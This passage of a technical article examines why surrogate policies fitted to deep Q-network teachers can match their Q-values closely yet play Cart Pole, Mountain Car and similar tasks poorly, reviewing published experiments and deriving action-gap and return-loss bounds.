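# Why surrogate models with high regression fidelity can still fail to reproduce behavior

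## What is a surrogate policy, and what can it mean for one to be faithful?

A surrogate policy is a second, usually simpler model that researchers fit to the outputs of an agent that has already learned a task, called the teacher. The teacher is typically a large neural network, while the surrogate may be a decision tree, a linear formula or a smaller network. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) surveyed methods for explaining such agents and found that most mimic and simplify a complex model instead of designing a simple one from the start. Researchers use "faithful" for at least four relations between surrogate and teacher, and a surrogate can satisfy some of them but not others.

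### The basic concepts, in Cart Pole

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Cart Pole is a standard small test problem in which a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. In the version from Gymnasium, a widely used software library, the state at each step is described by four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version).

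The return is the total reward of one episode. In Cart Pole, it is the number of steps the agent lasted, up to a maximum of 500. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

Many agents choose their actions by way of Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it for an episode of T steps in essentially this form:

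$$Q^{\pi}_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, s the state, a an action and r the reward. Some versions also discount later rewards. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each action in a given state, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Suppose the pole leans to the right and the network outputs 180 for a push to the right and 176 for a push to the left. The agent pushes right. Its choice depends only on which value is larger, and the two values differ by about 2%.

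### Why people fit surrogates, and to what

One reason to build a surrogate is to make the policy readable. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) fitted trees with a small linear formula in each leaf to the Q-values of a DQN. The paper extracts rules from the Cart Pole tree, for instance that a push to the right is worth more when the pole tilts right at a velocity below 0.5.

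Another use of a surrogate is to prove things about it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, computed how far a state in the video game Pong can shift before a decision tree changes its action. This took under 3 seconds per state. A leading verification tool for neural networks, applied to a network at the same five states, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out on the fifth after an hour.

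The third reason is to make the policy smaller. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained networks with a fifteenth of their teachers' parameters that scored about as well as the teachers across ten Atari games. Engineers still use distillation for this purpose. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes compressing controllers for mobile networks while trying to keep the teacher's ability to generalize.

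Building a surrogate for any purpose requires choosing which of the teacher's outputs it should match. Rusu and colleagues compared three targets. Here, q is the teacher's vector of Q-values in a recorded state, and a hat marks the surrogate's quantities.

- **The Q-values themselves.** The surrogate minimizes the squared error, $\sum_i \lVert q_i-\hat q_i\rVert^2$.
- **The chosen action.** The surrogate maximizes the probability it gives to the teacher's best action $a_i^*$, which means minimizing $-\sum_i \log \hat\pi(a_i^*\mid s_i)$. This throws away how much better the best action was.
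- **Action probabilities.** A formula called the softmax first turns the teacher's Q-values into probabilities, $p_i(a)\propto e^{q_i(a)/\tau}$, and the surrogate minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i\sum_a p_i(a)\log\frac{p_i(a)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s_i)}$, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.

In the third case, the temperature τ sets how much of the teacher's ranking the probabilities preserve. With the Cart Pole values of 180 and 176, a temperature of 4 gives probabilities of about 73% and 27%. At 0.01, the value Rusu and colleagues settled on for their games, practically all the probability falls on the push to the right. When actions are continuous, like a steering angle, the teacher's action is a number, and the usual loss is the squared error on the action.

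### Four senses of faithfulness

**Regression fidelity** is the closeness of the numerical outputs. With n recorded pairs of state and action, the mean absolute error is

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q(s_i,a_i)-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big|$$

The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared difference between the surrogate's outputs and the teacher's, so large errors count more. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the teacher's outputs from their mean, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

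**Action agreement** ignores the values and counts matching choices. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use the current form, for a set S of states:

$$F(\hat\pi,\pi)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\}$$

The bold 1 counts one for a match and zero otherwise.

Under **equal return**, a surrogate is faithful if its expected return $J(\hat\pi)$ is close to that of the original policy, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\sum_t r_t]$. Studies often report the ratio of the two. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rules to agents with continuous actions, reports this ratio as "performance" and the mean squared error on test data as "fidelity".

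**Equal distribution of trajectories** is the most demanding of the four. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a policy together with its environment makes some trajectories likely and others not:

$$P^{\pi}(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T)=\rho(s_1)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here ρ is the distribution of starting states, and P on the right describes how the environment responds. Two policies are behaviorally equivalent if they produce the same distribution over trajectories, exactly or within a stated tolerance. One way to state the tolerance is to bound the squared Hellinger distance, $D=\tfrac12\sum\big(\sqrt{P^{\pi}}-\sqrt{P^{\hat\pi}}\big)^2$, summed over all trajectories. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no trajectories in common.

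### Which implies which

If the surrogate's outputs equal the teacher's in every state, both models choose the same actions, provided they break ties in the same way. Every factor in the trajectory formula is then the same for both, and so is the return. For a deterministic teacher, this condition is slightly stronger than necessary. The surrogate only needs to match the teacher's action in every state the teacher can reach, because it can leave the teacher's path only by choosing a different action in one of those states.

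None of this holds when the surrogate's outputs are only close to the original's on average in a sample, rather than equal in every state. If the original outputs 180 and 176, as before, and the surrogate predicts 177 and 178, its errors are 3 and 2, under 2% of the values, but it pushes the cart the wrong way. Liu and colleagues state that perfect fidelity implies a perfect match in play, but in their experiments approximate fidelity did not imply a good match. Even full action agreement on a sample doesn't guarantee the same play, because Cart Pole's states are continuous and an episode will almost never revisit a sampled state exactly.

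Regression fidelity is also not necessary for equal behavior. Adding 50 to every Q-value produces a mean absolute error of 50 but changes no choices. A surrogate fitted only to actions may have no Q-values to compare.

Action agreement and return can rank surrogates in opposite orders. Bastani and colleagues constructed a corridor in which the agent starts in the middle. The teacher walks left and, one step before the end, turns down into a state worth T points. A surrogate that always walks left matches the teacher everywhere on its way except at that turning, and earns nothing. A surrogate that always walks right disagrees with the teacher at every step until it reaches the right-hand end, where it earns T minus a fraction of a point. The first surrogate is much the better copy by action agreement, but the second is better by return. The second earns nearly the same return as the teacher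 by walking the opposite way, so a similar return is weak evidence of similar behavior.

Such coincidences are common when the return is capped. In the same work, Bastani and colleagues trained one Cart Pole controller to balance the pole while driving the cart to the right and another to balance it without doing so. The trees they extracted from both scored a perfect 200. In their toy version of Pong, the network scored the maximum of 250, averaged over 50 games, and a tree with 31 nodes also scored 250. A formal check then found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle can oscillate and miss it. The network did not have this failure, though Bastani and colleagues could not rule out others in it. Presumably the tree's true expected return was slightly below 250, and ordinary play was too small a sample to reveal it.

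Closeness of trajectories does imply closeness of return. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates this result from Foster and colleagues. If the total reward always lies between 0 and R and the teacher is deterministic, the teacher's return exceeds the surrogate's by at most a constant times R·D. For a randomized teacher the bound is looser, with an added term in the square root of D. In Cart Pole, where R is 500, a distance of 0.01 would limit the loss to about 5 steps times that constant. Conversely, for any two policies, there is a reward function under which their returns differ by at least the order of D. For example, a reward for moving to the right would have given the two Cart Pole controllers different returns.

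So two policies with equal return agree on just one of the many numbers that could be computed for them. *BXRL* (2026) makes this explicit by defining a behavior measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy. This report uses "reproducing behavior" to mean trajectory equality, because trajectory equality guarantees equal return under every reward.

### Every average runs over some set of states

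An error rate or a share of matching actions is an average, and it depends on which states go into it. Each policy has its own distribution of visited states,

$$d^{\pi}(s)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t=s)$$

so the same surrogate has one rate of disagreement over the teacher's states and another over its own. A competent Cart Pole teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, and its records will contain few steep leans. A surrogate that makes an early mistake may face a steep lean within a few steps, in a region where nobody has measured its error.

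Researchers usually fit surrogates on states the teacher visited, although *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that one can query the teacher in any state. The visited states can come from the teacher's training or from the finished teacher. Liu and colleagues used two datasets, one recorded throughout the DQN's training and one recorded while the trained network played. Qian and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of the finished agent per environment and call the resulting data consistent with its behavior "by construction". This is true of the labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the data cover the states the surrogate will reach when it acts.

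For the return, the surrogate's own states are the ones that count. A lemma in Bastani and colleagues gives the exact relation for a deterministic teacher:

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\hat\pi}}\Big[Q^{\pi}_t(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi}_t(s,\hat\pi(s))\Big]$$

The bracket is the teacher's Q-value for its own choice minus its Q-value for the surrogate's choice. This is the expected return lost if the surrogate makes this one choice and the teacher takes over afterwards. The expectation is over the states that the surrogate visits at step t, so a test on the teacher's recordings averages over a different distribution of states.

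### Building an agent or interpreting one

The right measure depends on what the surrogate is for. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, argues that researchers often leave that purpose unspecified, then fit a surrogate by one standard and judge it by another. The argument extends one that Zhou made in 2004 about extracting rules from classifiers. Wherever the original model is wrong, the extracted rules can either copy the mistake to improve fidelity or correct it to improve accuracy, but not both.

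The conflict is worse for agents. There are no correct actions to compare against, so expected return has to replace accuracy, and there are "many ways to obtain identical overall task performance". Fidelity can be defined in several ways too, because one can average it over the teacher's states, the surrogate's states, or a selection that someone finds interesting. Bewley also considers matching how often each state-action pair occurs. A perfect match would make the policies identical, but a surrogate simple enough to read will generally not achieve one, and getting closer to it need not steadily improve either fidelity or return.

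Bewley recommends choosing between two aims. To build a transparent agent, one should maximize the surrogate's return and treat the teacher as a training aid that can be discarded. If the goal is instead to interpret an existing agent, the surrogate is a tool for studying that agent and should maximize some form of fidelity. For interpretation, a surrogate that outperforms its teacher is a problem because it hides the teacher's weaknesses.

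A recent result shows how much the choice matters. Qian and colleagues fitted two surrogates to a DQN trained on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. A decision tree agreed with the DQN on 78% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed on 73% and earned 198.4%. The regression is clearly the better model for a builder. As an account of what the DQN does, it is slightly worse than the tree by agreement, and its return, nearly double the DQN's, is a sign that it behaves quite differently. Qian and colleagues present the surrogates as a way to understand the original policy but make return their primary measure and agreement a secondary one, which looks like the confusion Bewley had in mind.

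Bewley goes further and says that an interpreter should not consider running the surrogate at all, any more than one would field sports analytics software in a soccer match. That seems too strict. Explaining only why the agent pushed left in a given state doesn't require running the surrogate. But if the surrogate is meant to predict where the agent will be 200 steps from now, we can test it directly by letting it act and comparing its trajectories, rather than its return, with the teacher's.

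The distinction matters most in practice for verification. Bewley criticizes Bastani and colleagues for analyzing a tree to prove properties of the network behind it. Their stated goal, however, was to learn tree policies that can be verified, and a proof about the tree is sufficient if the tree is what is deployed. If the network is deployed instead, the objection holds. In the toy Pong example, the check found a flaw in the tree that the network did not share. Similarly, a proof that the tree is safe would not carry over to the network unless the two also behave alike in the situations the proof covers.

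## How badly have surrogates with accurate value predictions played?

In each of two experiments, from 2018 and 2024, some surrogates predicted the teacher's Q-values with comparatively small error but still failed at the game.

### Regression trees fitted to a deep Q-network

A regression tree sorts each state into a leaf by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pole's angle exceeds some threshold, and the leaf supplies a number. The linear model U-tree of Liu and colleagues has a linear formula in each leaf instead, and a separate tree for each action. In leaf N, with J features of the state, the prediction is

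$$\hat Q(s,a)=w_{N0}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_{Nj}\,s_j$$

The tree learns from batches of streamed data. For each batch, gradient descent adjusts the weights in every leaf to reduce the squared difference between the tree's predictions and the teacher's Q-values. If a leaf's error barely improves, the algorithm splits it in two at the threshold that minimizes the variance of Q-values within the halves.

The U-tree was compared with five other methods. CART, a standard method, gives each leaf the mean Q-value of its training examples. M5 grows a large tree and then prunes it, either as a "regression tree" with constant leaves or as a "model tree" with linear formulas in the leaves. CART and both forms of M5 are batch methods, which fit the whole dataset at once. FIMT and its extension FIMT-AF learn from a stream, as the U-tree does, but update after every example.

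The games were Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Flappy Bird. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. The score drops by one point each step and the episode ends after 200 steps, so a score of −200 means the car never reached the top. In Flappy Bird, the player steers a bird between pipes, and the state is four consecutive screen images.

Liu and colleagues built their "experience training" dataset by recording the DQN while it learned, for 150,000 steps in Mountain Car, 70,000 in Cart Pole and 20,000 in Flappy Bird. They then used the trained DQN to compute a Q-value for every recorded state-action pair, and measured each tree's error on a held-out 10% of the data. For "active play", the trained DQN played again, with the share of random actions falling from 100% to zero. The surrogates learned from 30,000 of these steps and were tested on another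 10,000. Liu and colleagues used active play only for the streaming methods.

Each surrogate then played 100 games, always taking the action with the highest predicted Q-value. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) and the average score. The trees come from experience training except where marked.

| | Mountain Car: MAE | Score | Cart Pole: MAE | Score | Flappy Bird: MAE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
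| M5 model tree | 0.183 | −178.72 | 19.06 | 49.99 | 0.016 | 78.26 |
| M5 regression tree | 0.265 | −200.00 | 25.74 | 65.59 | 0.027 | 42.14 |
| CART | 0.284 | −157.19 | 15.97 | 100.52 | 0.018 | 79.13 |
| U-tree | 0.467 | −154.57 | 13.83 | 145.80 | 0.019 | 97.62 |
| FIMT-AF | 2.760 | −197.22 | 31.78 | 37.25 | – | – |
| FIMT | 3.766 | −190.41 | 43.45 | 42.88 | – | – |
| U-tree, active play | 0.475 | −149.91 | 14.23 | 147.91 | 0.024 | 103.32 |
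| Teacher (DQN) | | −126.43 | | 175.52 | | 123.42 |

In Mountain Car, the M5 model tree had less than half the U-tree's error but took 24 more steps on average. Its error of 0.183 was under 1% of the size of the Q-values in the rules that Liu and colleagues extracted for this game, which were about −25 to −29. The M5 regression tree had the second-lowest error but never reached the top of the hill. FIMT had 14 times that tree's error and did slightly better.

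The same reversal occurred in Flappy Bird. The M5 model tree had the lowest error, but the U-tree outscored it by 19 points. The U-tree had the highest root mean square error of the four trees, at 0.043 against 0.030 for the M5 model tree. The M5 model tree also scored no better than an older kind of U-tree that learned the game directly, without a teacher, and scored 78.51.

In Cart Pole, by contrast, the U-tree had the lowest error and lasted longest, and CART came second on both. Across the six trees from experience training, the rank correlation between accuracy and score works out at 0.89 in Cart Pole and 0.03 in Mountain Car. More accurate trees therefore did not generally play worse, but accuracy was only loosely related to score, and the strength of the relation varied by game. Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the scores, so a difference as small as that between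 CART and the M5 model tree in Flappy Bird may be due to chance.

### Coverage against optimality

Liu and colleagues explain the reversal as a trade-off between coverage (matching the teacher across much of the state space) and optimality (matching it in the states that matter most for the score). They watched the batch trees play and saw poor choices in key situations, such as when the pole tilts with high velocity. In their account, the DQN took many bad actions early in its training, and the batch trees fit this early experience as closely as the rest of the data. The U-tree works through the data in order and ends up fitting the most recent steps best.

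The trees did not learn bad actions from the early data, because the labels came from the finished DQN, even for the earliest states. If the half-trained network once pushed the cart the wrong way, the dataset pairs that push with the low Q-value that the finished network assigns to it, and a tree that fits the label will also give the push a low value. The early data could still have wasted the trees' capacity. A tree places its splits where they most reduce the error over the whole dataset, so when the data include many failed attempts, more splits go to situations that a competent player rarely meets. The held-out tenth has the same mix of states, so the measured error would not reveal the problem.

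A direct test would fit CART and M5 only to the finished DQN's play. Liu and colleagues considered batch methods inapplicable in that setting, although one could save the 30,000 steps and fit them as a batch. The streaming methods ran in both settings but give only weak support. The U-tree scored about 5 points higher in Mountain Car, 2 in Cart Pole and 6 in Flappy Bird when it learned from active play. FIMT and FIMT-AF gained about a point at most in Mountain Car and lost 2 and 8 steps in Cart Pole. These changes are small compared with the differences between kinds of tree, and they are hard to interpret because the two settings differ in the amount of data and active play begins with random actions.

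The weighting of early experience can't explain a difference between two of the batch methods. CART and the M5 regression tree both have constant leaves, and both gave equal weight to the same Mountain Car data. Their errors were nearly the same, yet CART averaged 157 steps to the goal and the M5 tree never reached it. One visible difference is the number of leaves, 1,772 for CART and 780 for the M5 tree. In Cart Pole, CART grew 55,531 leaves from about 63,000 training examples, while the M5 regression tree had 615. Liu and colleagues take CART's size as a sign of overfitting, but it may have helped in play, because a tree with constant leaves can change its action only where the state crosses from one leaf into another. The experiment did not vary the number of leaves separately, so this is a guess.

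### Two teachers with the same score

In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard (2024) revisited the U-tree to test whether its play depends on how well the teacher withstands noise. They used Mountain Car, Cart Pole with a 500-step limit, and Acrobot, in which the player loses a point per step, for up to 500 steps, until it swings a two-link chain up to a target height.

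One DQN was trained for each game and saved twice, first when its average score reached a target and again when it met that target at least 1,000 episodes later. The two saved versions served as teachers with nearly equal scores.

Green and Sheppard measure robustness by adding noise to the teacher's Q-values, although their introduction describes it as tolerance of noise in the observations. The teacher first plays ten rounds of 20 episodes without noise, and the median score of its worst round becomes the cutoff. They then add random noise, uniform between −b and b, to the Q-values and increase b until the teacher's median score falls below the cutoff. They report the tolerated noise as a mean square, which for uniform noise is b²/3. In Cart Pole the values were 0.019 and 0.066, so b was about 0.24 for one teacher and 0.45 for the other. Unexpectedly, the teacher with less training tolerated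 more noise in Cart Pole, whereas the one with more training did in the other two games.

They then fitted U-trees to 30,000 steps of active play from each teacher, using four pruning variants with five trees each. The table gives the range across the four variants. Errors are median absolute errors, scores are medians per episode, and the values of b are approximate.

| Game | Teacher | b | Surrogates' error | Surrogates' score | Teacher's score | Random play |
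|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Less tolerant | 0.24 | 1.13 to 3.30 | 15.2 to 19.4 | 500 | 21.4 |
| Cart Pole | More tolerant | 0.45 | 1.31 to 1.60 | 53.9 to 74.9 | 500 | 21.4 |
| Mountain Car | Less tolerant | 76 | 131 to 158 | −200 | −146.5 | −200 |
| Mountain Car | More tolerant | 109 | 462 to 497 | −155.5 to −152.8 | −141.3 | −200 |
| Acrobot | Less tolerant | 1.0 | 25.3 to 25.9 | −397 to −306 | −78.0 | −500 |
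| Acrobot | More tolerant | 1.1 | 20.7 to 22.0 | −352 to −247 | −75.0 | −500 |

The worst result was in Cart Pole, where the surrogate with a median error of 1.13 kept the pole up for 15.2 steps, fewer than random play. Its teacher lasted the full 500. With the same pruning, the surrogate of the more tolerant teacher had a slightly larger error, 1.34, but lasted 74.9 steps. In Mountain Car, the surrogates with errors of 131 to 158 never reached the top, but those with errors more than twice as large nearly matched their teacher. The pattern was weaker in Acrobot, where the more tolerant teacher's surrogates did clearly better in only two of the four variants.

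Comparing errors between two teachers is risky because their Q-values may be on different scales. If we doubled all of a teacher's Q-values, it would play as before, but its surrogates' errors would double, and so would the noise it can withstand. Something like this seems to have happened in Mountain Car. With a reward of −1 per step and the discount factor of 0.99 that Green and Sheppard used, true Q-values must lie between −100 and 0, so an error of 460 is larger than the entire range. A teacher that plays normally under noise of ±109 presumably outputs Q-values far larger in magnitude than any real return.

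One crude correction is to divide each surrogate's error by the noise its teacher tolerates. For the two Cart Pole surrogates above, this gives 4.7 and 3.0, which ranks them in the same order as their play. An error of 1.13 is large by this measure, since noise beyond ±0.24 was enough to spoil the teacher's own play. The correction fails in Mountain Car, where the surrogates that never reached the goal score about 2 and the good ones score over 4.

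Comparing surrogates of the same teacher avoids the problem of scale. For the less tolerant Cart Pole teacher, pruning cut the value error from 3.30 to 1.13, but the surrogates' survival fell from 19.4 steps to 15.2. For the more tolerant teacher, pruning cut the error from 1.60 to 1.34, and survival rose from 53.9 steps to 74.9. The first teacher's surrogates all failed, so the order of their scores may mean little, but cutting their value error by two-thirds did not improve their play.

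The error figures are also flawed because Green and Sheppard computed them on predictions averaged over the five trees of each variant, whereas each tree played alone. Averaging cancels errors that the trees do not share. If the five trees' errors were independent and equally large, a single tree would typically be off by √5, or about 2.2, times the reported amount. The median is also insensitive to rare large errors. For Liu and colleagues' U-tree in Cart Pole under active play, the root mean square error was three times the mean absolute error, which suggests that a minority of predictions were very bad.

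### Did the surrogates reach states the teacher never mastered?

Green and Sheppard infer from the failures in Cart Pole and Mountain Car that the surrogate reaches parts of the state space where the teacher "had not established a robust policy." If so, the surrogate's first mistakes lead to unfamiliar states where the Q-values it learned to copy are unreliable, and even an exact copy of the teacher might fail to recover. Green and Sheppard suggest training the teacher further on the states the surrogate visits, then fitting a new surrogate.

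This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. Green and Sheppard do not report which states the surrogates reached, or whether the teacher could have recovered from them. One could test recovery by letting a surrogate play ten steps of Cart Pole and then handing control to the teacher. A simpler explanation would also fit the results. The less tolerant teacher's Q-values for the two actions may be closer together, so errors of a given size would reverse more of its choices, even in familiar states. The noise test can't distinguish between these explanations, because a teacher may pass it either by rarely changing its action under noise or by recovering well after a wrong action.

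The evidence about tolerance is also thin. There was one training run per game, so each comparison rests on a single pair of teachers, which may differ in other ways. The Cart Pole result does show that two teachers with identical perfect scores can yield surrogates where one lasts several times as long as the other.

### Surrogates fitted to actions instead of values

Trees fitted to actions can help show whether the mismatch is specific to fitting Q-values. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) fitted trees of different depths to a DQN's chosen actions. They compared two ways of predicting how well a tree would play. The first was action agreement over a grid of states. The second was a different kind of value error, the difference between the returns that the tree and the DQN earned from a grid of starting states.

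In Mountain Car, agreement with the DQN's actions was a better guide to how well a tree played than value error was. For ordinary decision trees, agreement rose steadily with depth, and trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly beat the DQN, even though their value error gradually increased. In Cart Pole, neither measure clearly tracked how well "soft" trees, which branch by probability, played. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that this was because their grid contained many states that a competent controller rarely reaches.

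The mismatch between error and return also appears in recent work with continuous actions. *ORCAID* compared surrogates on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, averaging over three teachers and three surrogates of each. A decision tree had a mean squared error of 0.056 on the actions and earned 17% of the teacher's return. RuleFit, which adds simple rules to a single linear formula, had a larger error of 0.077 but earned 85%. On a cart balancing a two-link pole, *ORCAID*'s own rules and a rival method called Cubist both had an error of 0.012, but the rules earned 103% of the teacher's return and Cubist earned 69%. All these surrogates had trained partly on states that they reached themselves, so adding such states did not make average error a reliable guide to return. *ORCAID* attributes the mismatch to small deviations that compound over an episode.

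## How can nearly correct values lead to the wrong action?

An agent that acts on Q-values compares only the actions available in its current state, so its behavior depends on the order of the Q-values within each state. Regression error is measured across all the recorded states, and Q-values often differ far more between states than between actions in the same state. A surrogate can therefore capture nearly all the variation in the data and still rank the actions wrongly. This may be why some of the trees with accurate predictions never got up the hill in Mountain Car.

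### Value and advantage

A Q-value splits into two parts:

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+A(s,a)$$

The state value V(s) is the average Q-value of the actions the policy might take in that state. The advantage A(s,a) is the action's Q-value minus that average. For the Cart Pole values of 180 and 176, a policy that pushes either way with equal probability has a state value of 178 and advantages of plus and minus 2. The action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values, is 4. V(s) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

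Suppose that V(s) has a standard deviation of 10 across the recorded states, and that in each state one of two actions has an advantage of 0.1 and the other of −0.1. The Q-values then have a variance of 10² + 0.1² = 100.01. If a surrogate predicts V(s) perfectly and outputs it for both actions, every prediction is off by 0.1, so

$$R^2=1-\frac{0.1^2}{100.01}\approx 0.9999$$

This surrogate's two outputs are always equal, so they contain no information about which action to take. The table compares it with three other surrogates of the same teacher.

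| What the surrogate predicts | R² | Action agreement |
|---|---|---|
| V alone, with ties broken at random | 0.9999 | 50% |
| V plus the two advantages, swapped | 0.9996 | 0% |
| The correct Q-values plus independent normal errors with standard deviation 1 | 0.99 | 56% |
| The overall mean plus the correct advantages | 0.0001 | 100% |

The squared error splits in the same way. If the surrogate's errors in a state are e(s,a) for k actions, with mean ē(s), then

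$$\frac1k\sum_a e(s,a)^2=\bar e(s)^2+\frac1k\sum_a\big(e(s,a)-\bar e(s)\big)^2$$

Only the second term can affect the choice of action. But fitting minimizes the sum, and when V varies much more than A, most of the possible improvement is in the first term. A tree with a limited number of leaves will put nearly all its splits where V changes.

The proportions in this example are plausible. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained an agent on the Atari game Seaquest and found an average action gap of about 0.04 over the states it visited, compared with an average state value of about 15. Rusu and colleagues attribute such small gaps to sparse rewards and to short time steps between actions. A Q-value measures the expected return from taking one action and then following the policy from the next step. In their Atari setup,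 the next step comes a fifteenth of a second later, and a good policy can usually undo a mistake that short.

Variation in V causes trouble, rather than its size. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether agents learn badly when the gap between action values is small relative to the values themselves. Adding rewards that raised every action value by 100 shrank the relative gaps, but performance did not suffer as that hypothesis predicted. The paper proposes instead that learning suffers when the gaps differ greatly in size from state to state.

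The way the data pair actions with states can also make a surrogate rank actions wrongly. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) constructs a case in which regression on values selects a predictor that fits better than the alternative but reverses the order of the actions, even with unlimited data. This requires state values that vary, a model that can't represent the variation, and a recorded policy that takes different actions in different states. For example, suppose half the states are good and worth about 100, half are bad and worth about 0, and pushing left is always worth 1 more than pushing right. If the recordings contain a left push in 90% of the bad states and 10% of the good ones, and a right push in the rest, a surrogate that can't tell good states from bad will learn an average value of about 11 for left and 90 for right.

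This problem is avoidable with a surrogate because the teacher can supply a Q-value for every action in each recorded state. The averages would then be 51 for left and 50 for right. Rusu and colleagues recorded all the Q-values, whereas Liu and colleagues recorded only the value of the action taken.

### When an error changes the choice

Suppose that in state s, every prediction is within ε of the teacher's Q-value. Let a* be the teacher's choice, b any other action and g(s) the action gap. Then

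$$\hat Q(s,a^*)-\hat Q(s,b)\;\ge\;\big(Q(s,a^*)-\varepsilon\big)-\big(Q(s,b)+\varepsilon\big)\;\ge\;g(s)-2\varepsilon$$

If the gap exceeds 2ε, the right-hand side is positive, so the surrogate makes the same choice as the teacher. Farahmand uses this fact in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* to analyze problems with two actions.

If the gap is smaller than 2ε, the choice can flip. With Q-values of 180 and 176, errors of just over 2 in opposite directions are enough. The choice flips exactly when the error on b exceeds the error on a* by more than the gap, so an error common to both actions doesn't change the choice, however large it is. Separate models are less likely to make the same errors, which is a drawback of fitting one for each action, as Liu and colleagues did with their U-trees.

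An average error also limits the number of flips, provided no gap is too small. With two actions, a flip requires the two absolute errors in a state to add up to at least the gap. If every gap is at least g, then

$$\text{share of states with a flip}\;\le\;\frac{2\,\mathrm{MAE}}{g}$$

where the MAE covers both actions in every state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) relies on a similar assumption about gaps to bound how often a learned policy disagrees with the optimal one. In the worked example, the surrogate that predicts V alone has an MAE of 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, so the bound is 100% and rules nothing out. Guaranteeing 95% agreement would take an MAE of 0.005, a twentieth as large.

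Even nearly identical networks often prefer different actions. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared Atari agents with copies of themselves from one training update earlier. The preferred action had changed in about 9% of states for one type of agent and 6% for another. When they asked over 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. Most of the changes were not swaps between equivalent actions, and a learning rule that widens action gaps made the changes much rarer.

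These figures also provide a baseline for action agreement. A surrogate that chooses the same action as such an agent in 91% of states matches it about as often as the agent's own policy from one update earlier does.

### What acting on wrong values can cost

Let π be the teacher's policy and $Q^\pi$ its true Q-values, with a reward k steps ahead discounted by $\gamma^k$. Suppose the surrogate's predictions are within ε of $Q^\pi$ for every action in every state, and the surrogate always takes the action with the highest prediction. If it chooses b where the teacher chooses a, its prediction for b is at least as high as for a, so the true Q-value of b is at most 2ε below that of a.

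Now let L be the largest loss of return, relative to the teacher, from any starting state. The surrogate loses at most 2ε through its current choice, and at most L from the next state onward, discounted by γ. Hence

$$L\le 2\varepsilon+\gamma L\quad\Rightarrow\quad L\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), Singh and Yee proved this bound for the case where π is the optimal policy, building on a result that Bertsekas published in 1987. They wanted to reassure people that small errors in values could not make performance arbitrarily bad.

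With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200ε. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates a factor of 198 from the version for state values and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". The bound is too loose to be useful for many tasks. If Cart Pole had no time limit, the largest possible discounted return would be 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With an error of 0.5, or half a percent of that maximum, the bound already allows a loss of the full 100.

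Even a small loss doesn't guarantee similar behavior, as Singh and Yee pointed out. Suppose the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal 500 steps away. At γ = 0.99, that point is worth 0.0066 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

The bound also depends on the worst-case error, which can be large even when the average error is small. If a surrogate is exactly right on 99% of recorded state-action pairs and off by 10 on the rest, its MAE is 0.1, but its ε is at least 10 and could be larger, because ε also covers states that nobody recorded. Acting greedily also tends to expose the worst errors, because a greedy policy picks a bad action if the surrogate overestimates its value by enough, while underestimating a bad action doesn't change the choice.

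Farahmand proved a bound that does use the average error. For two actions and an optimal teacher, it reduces to

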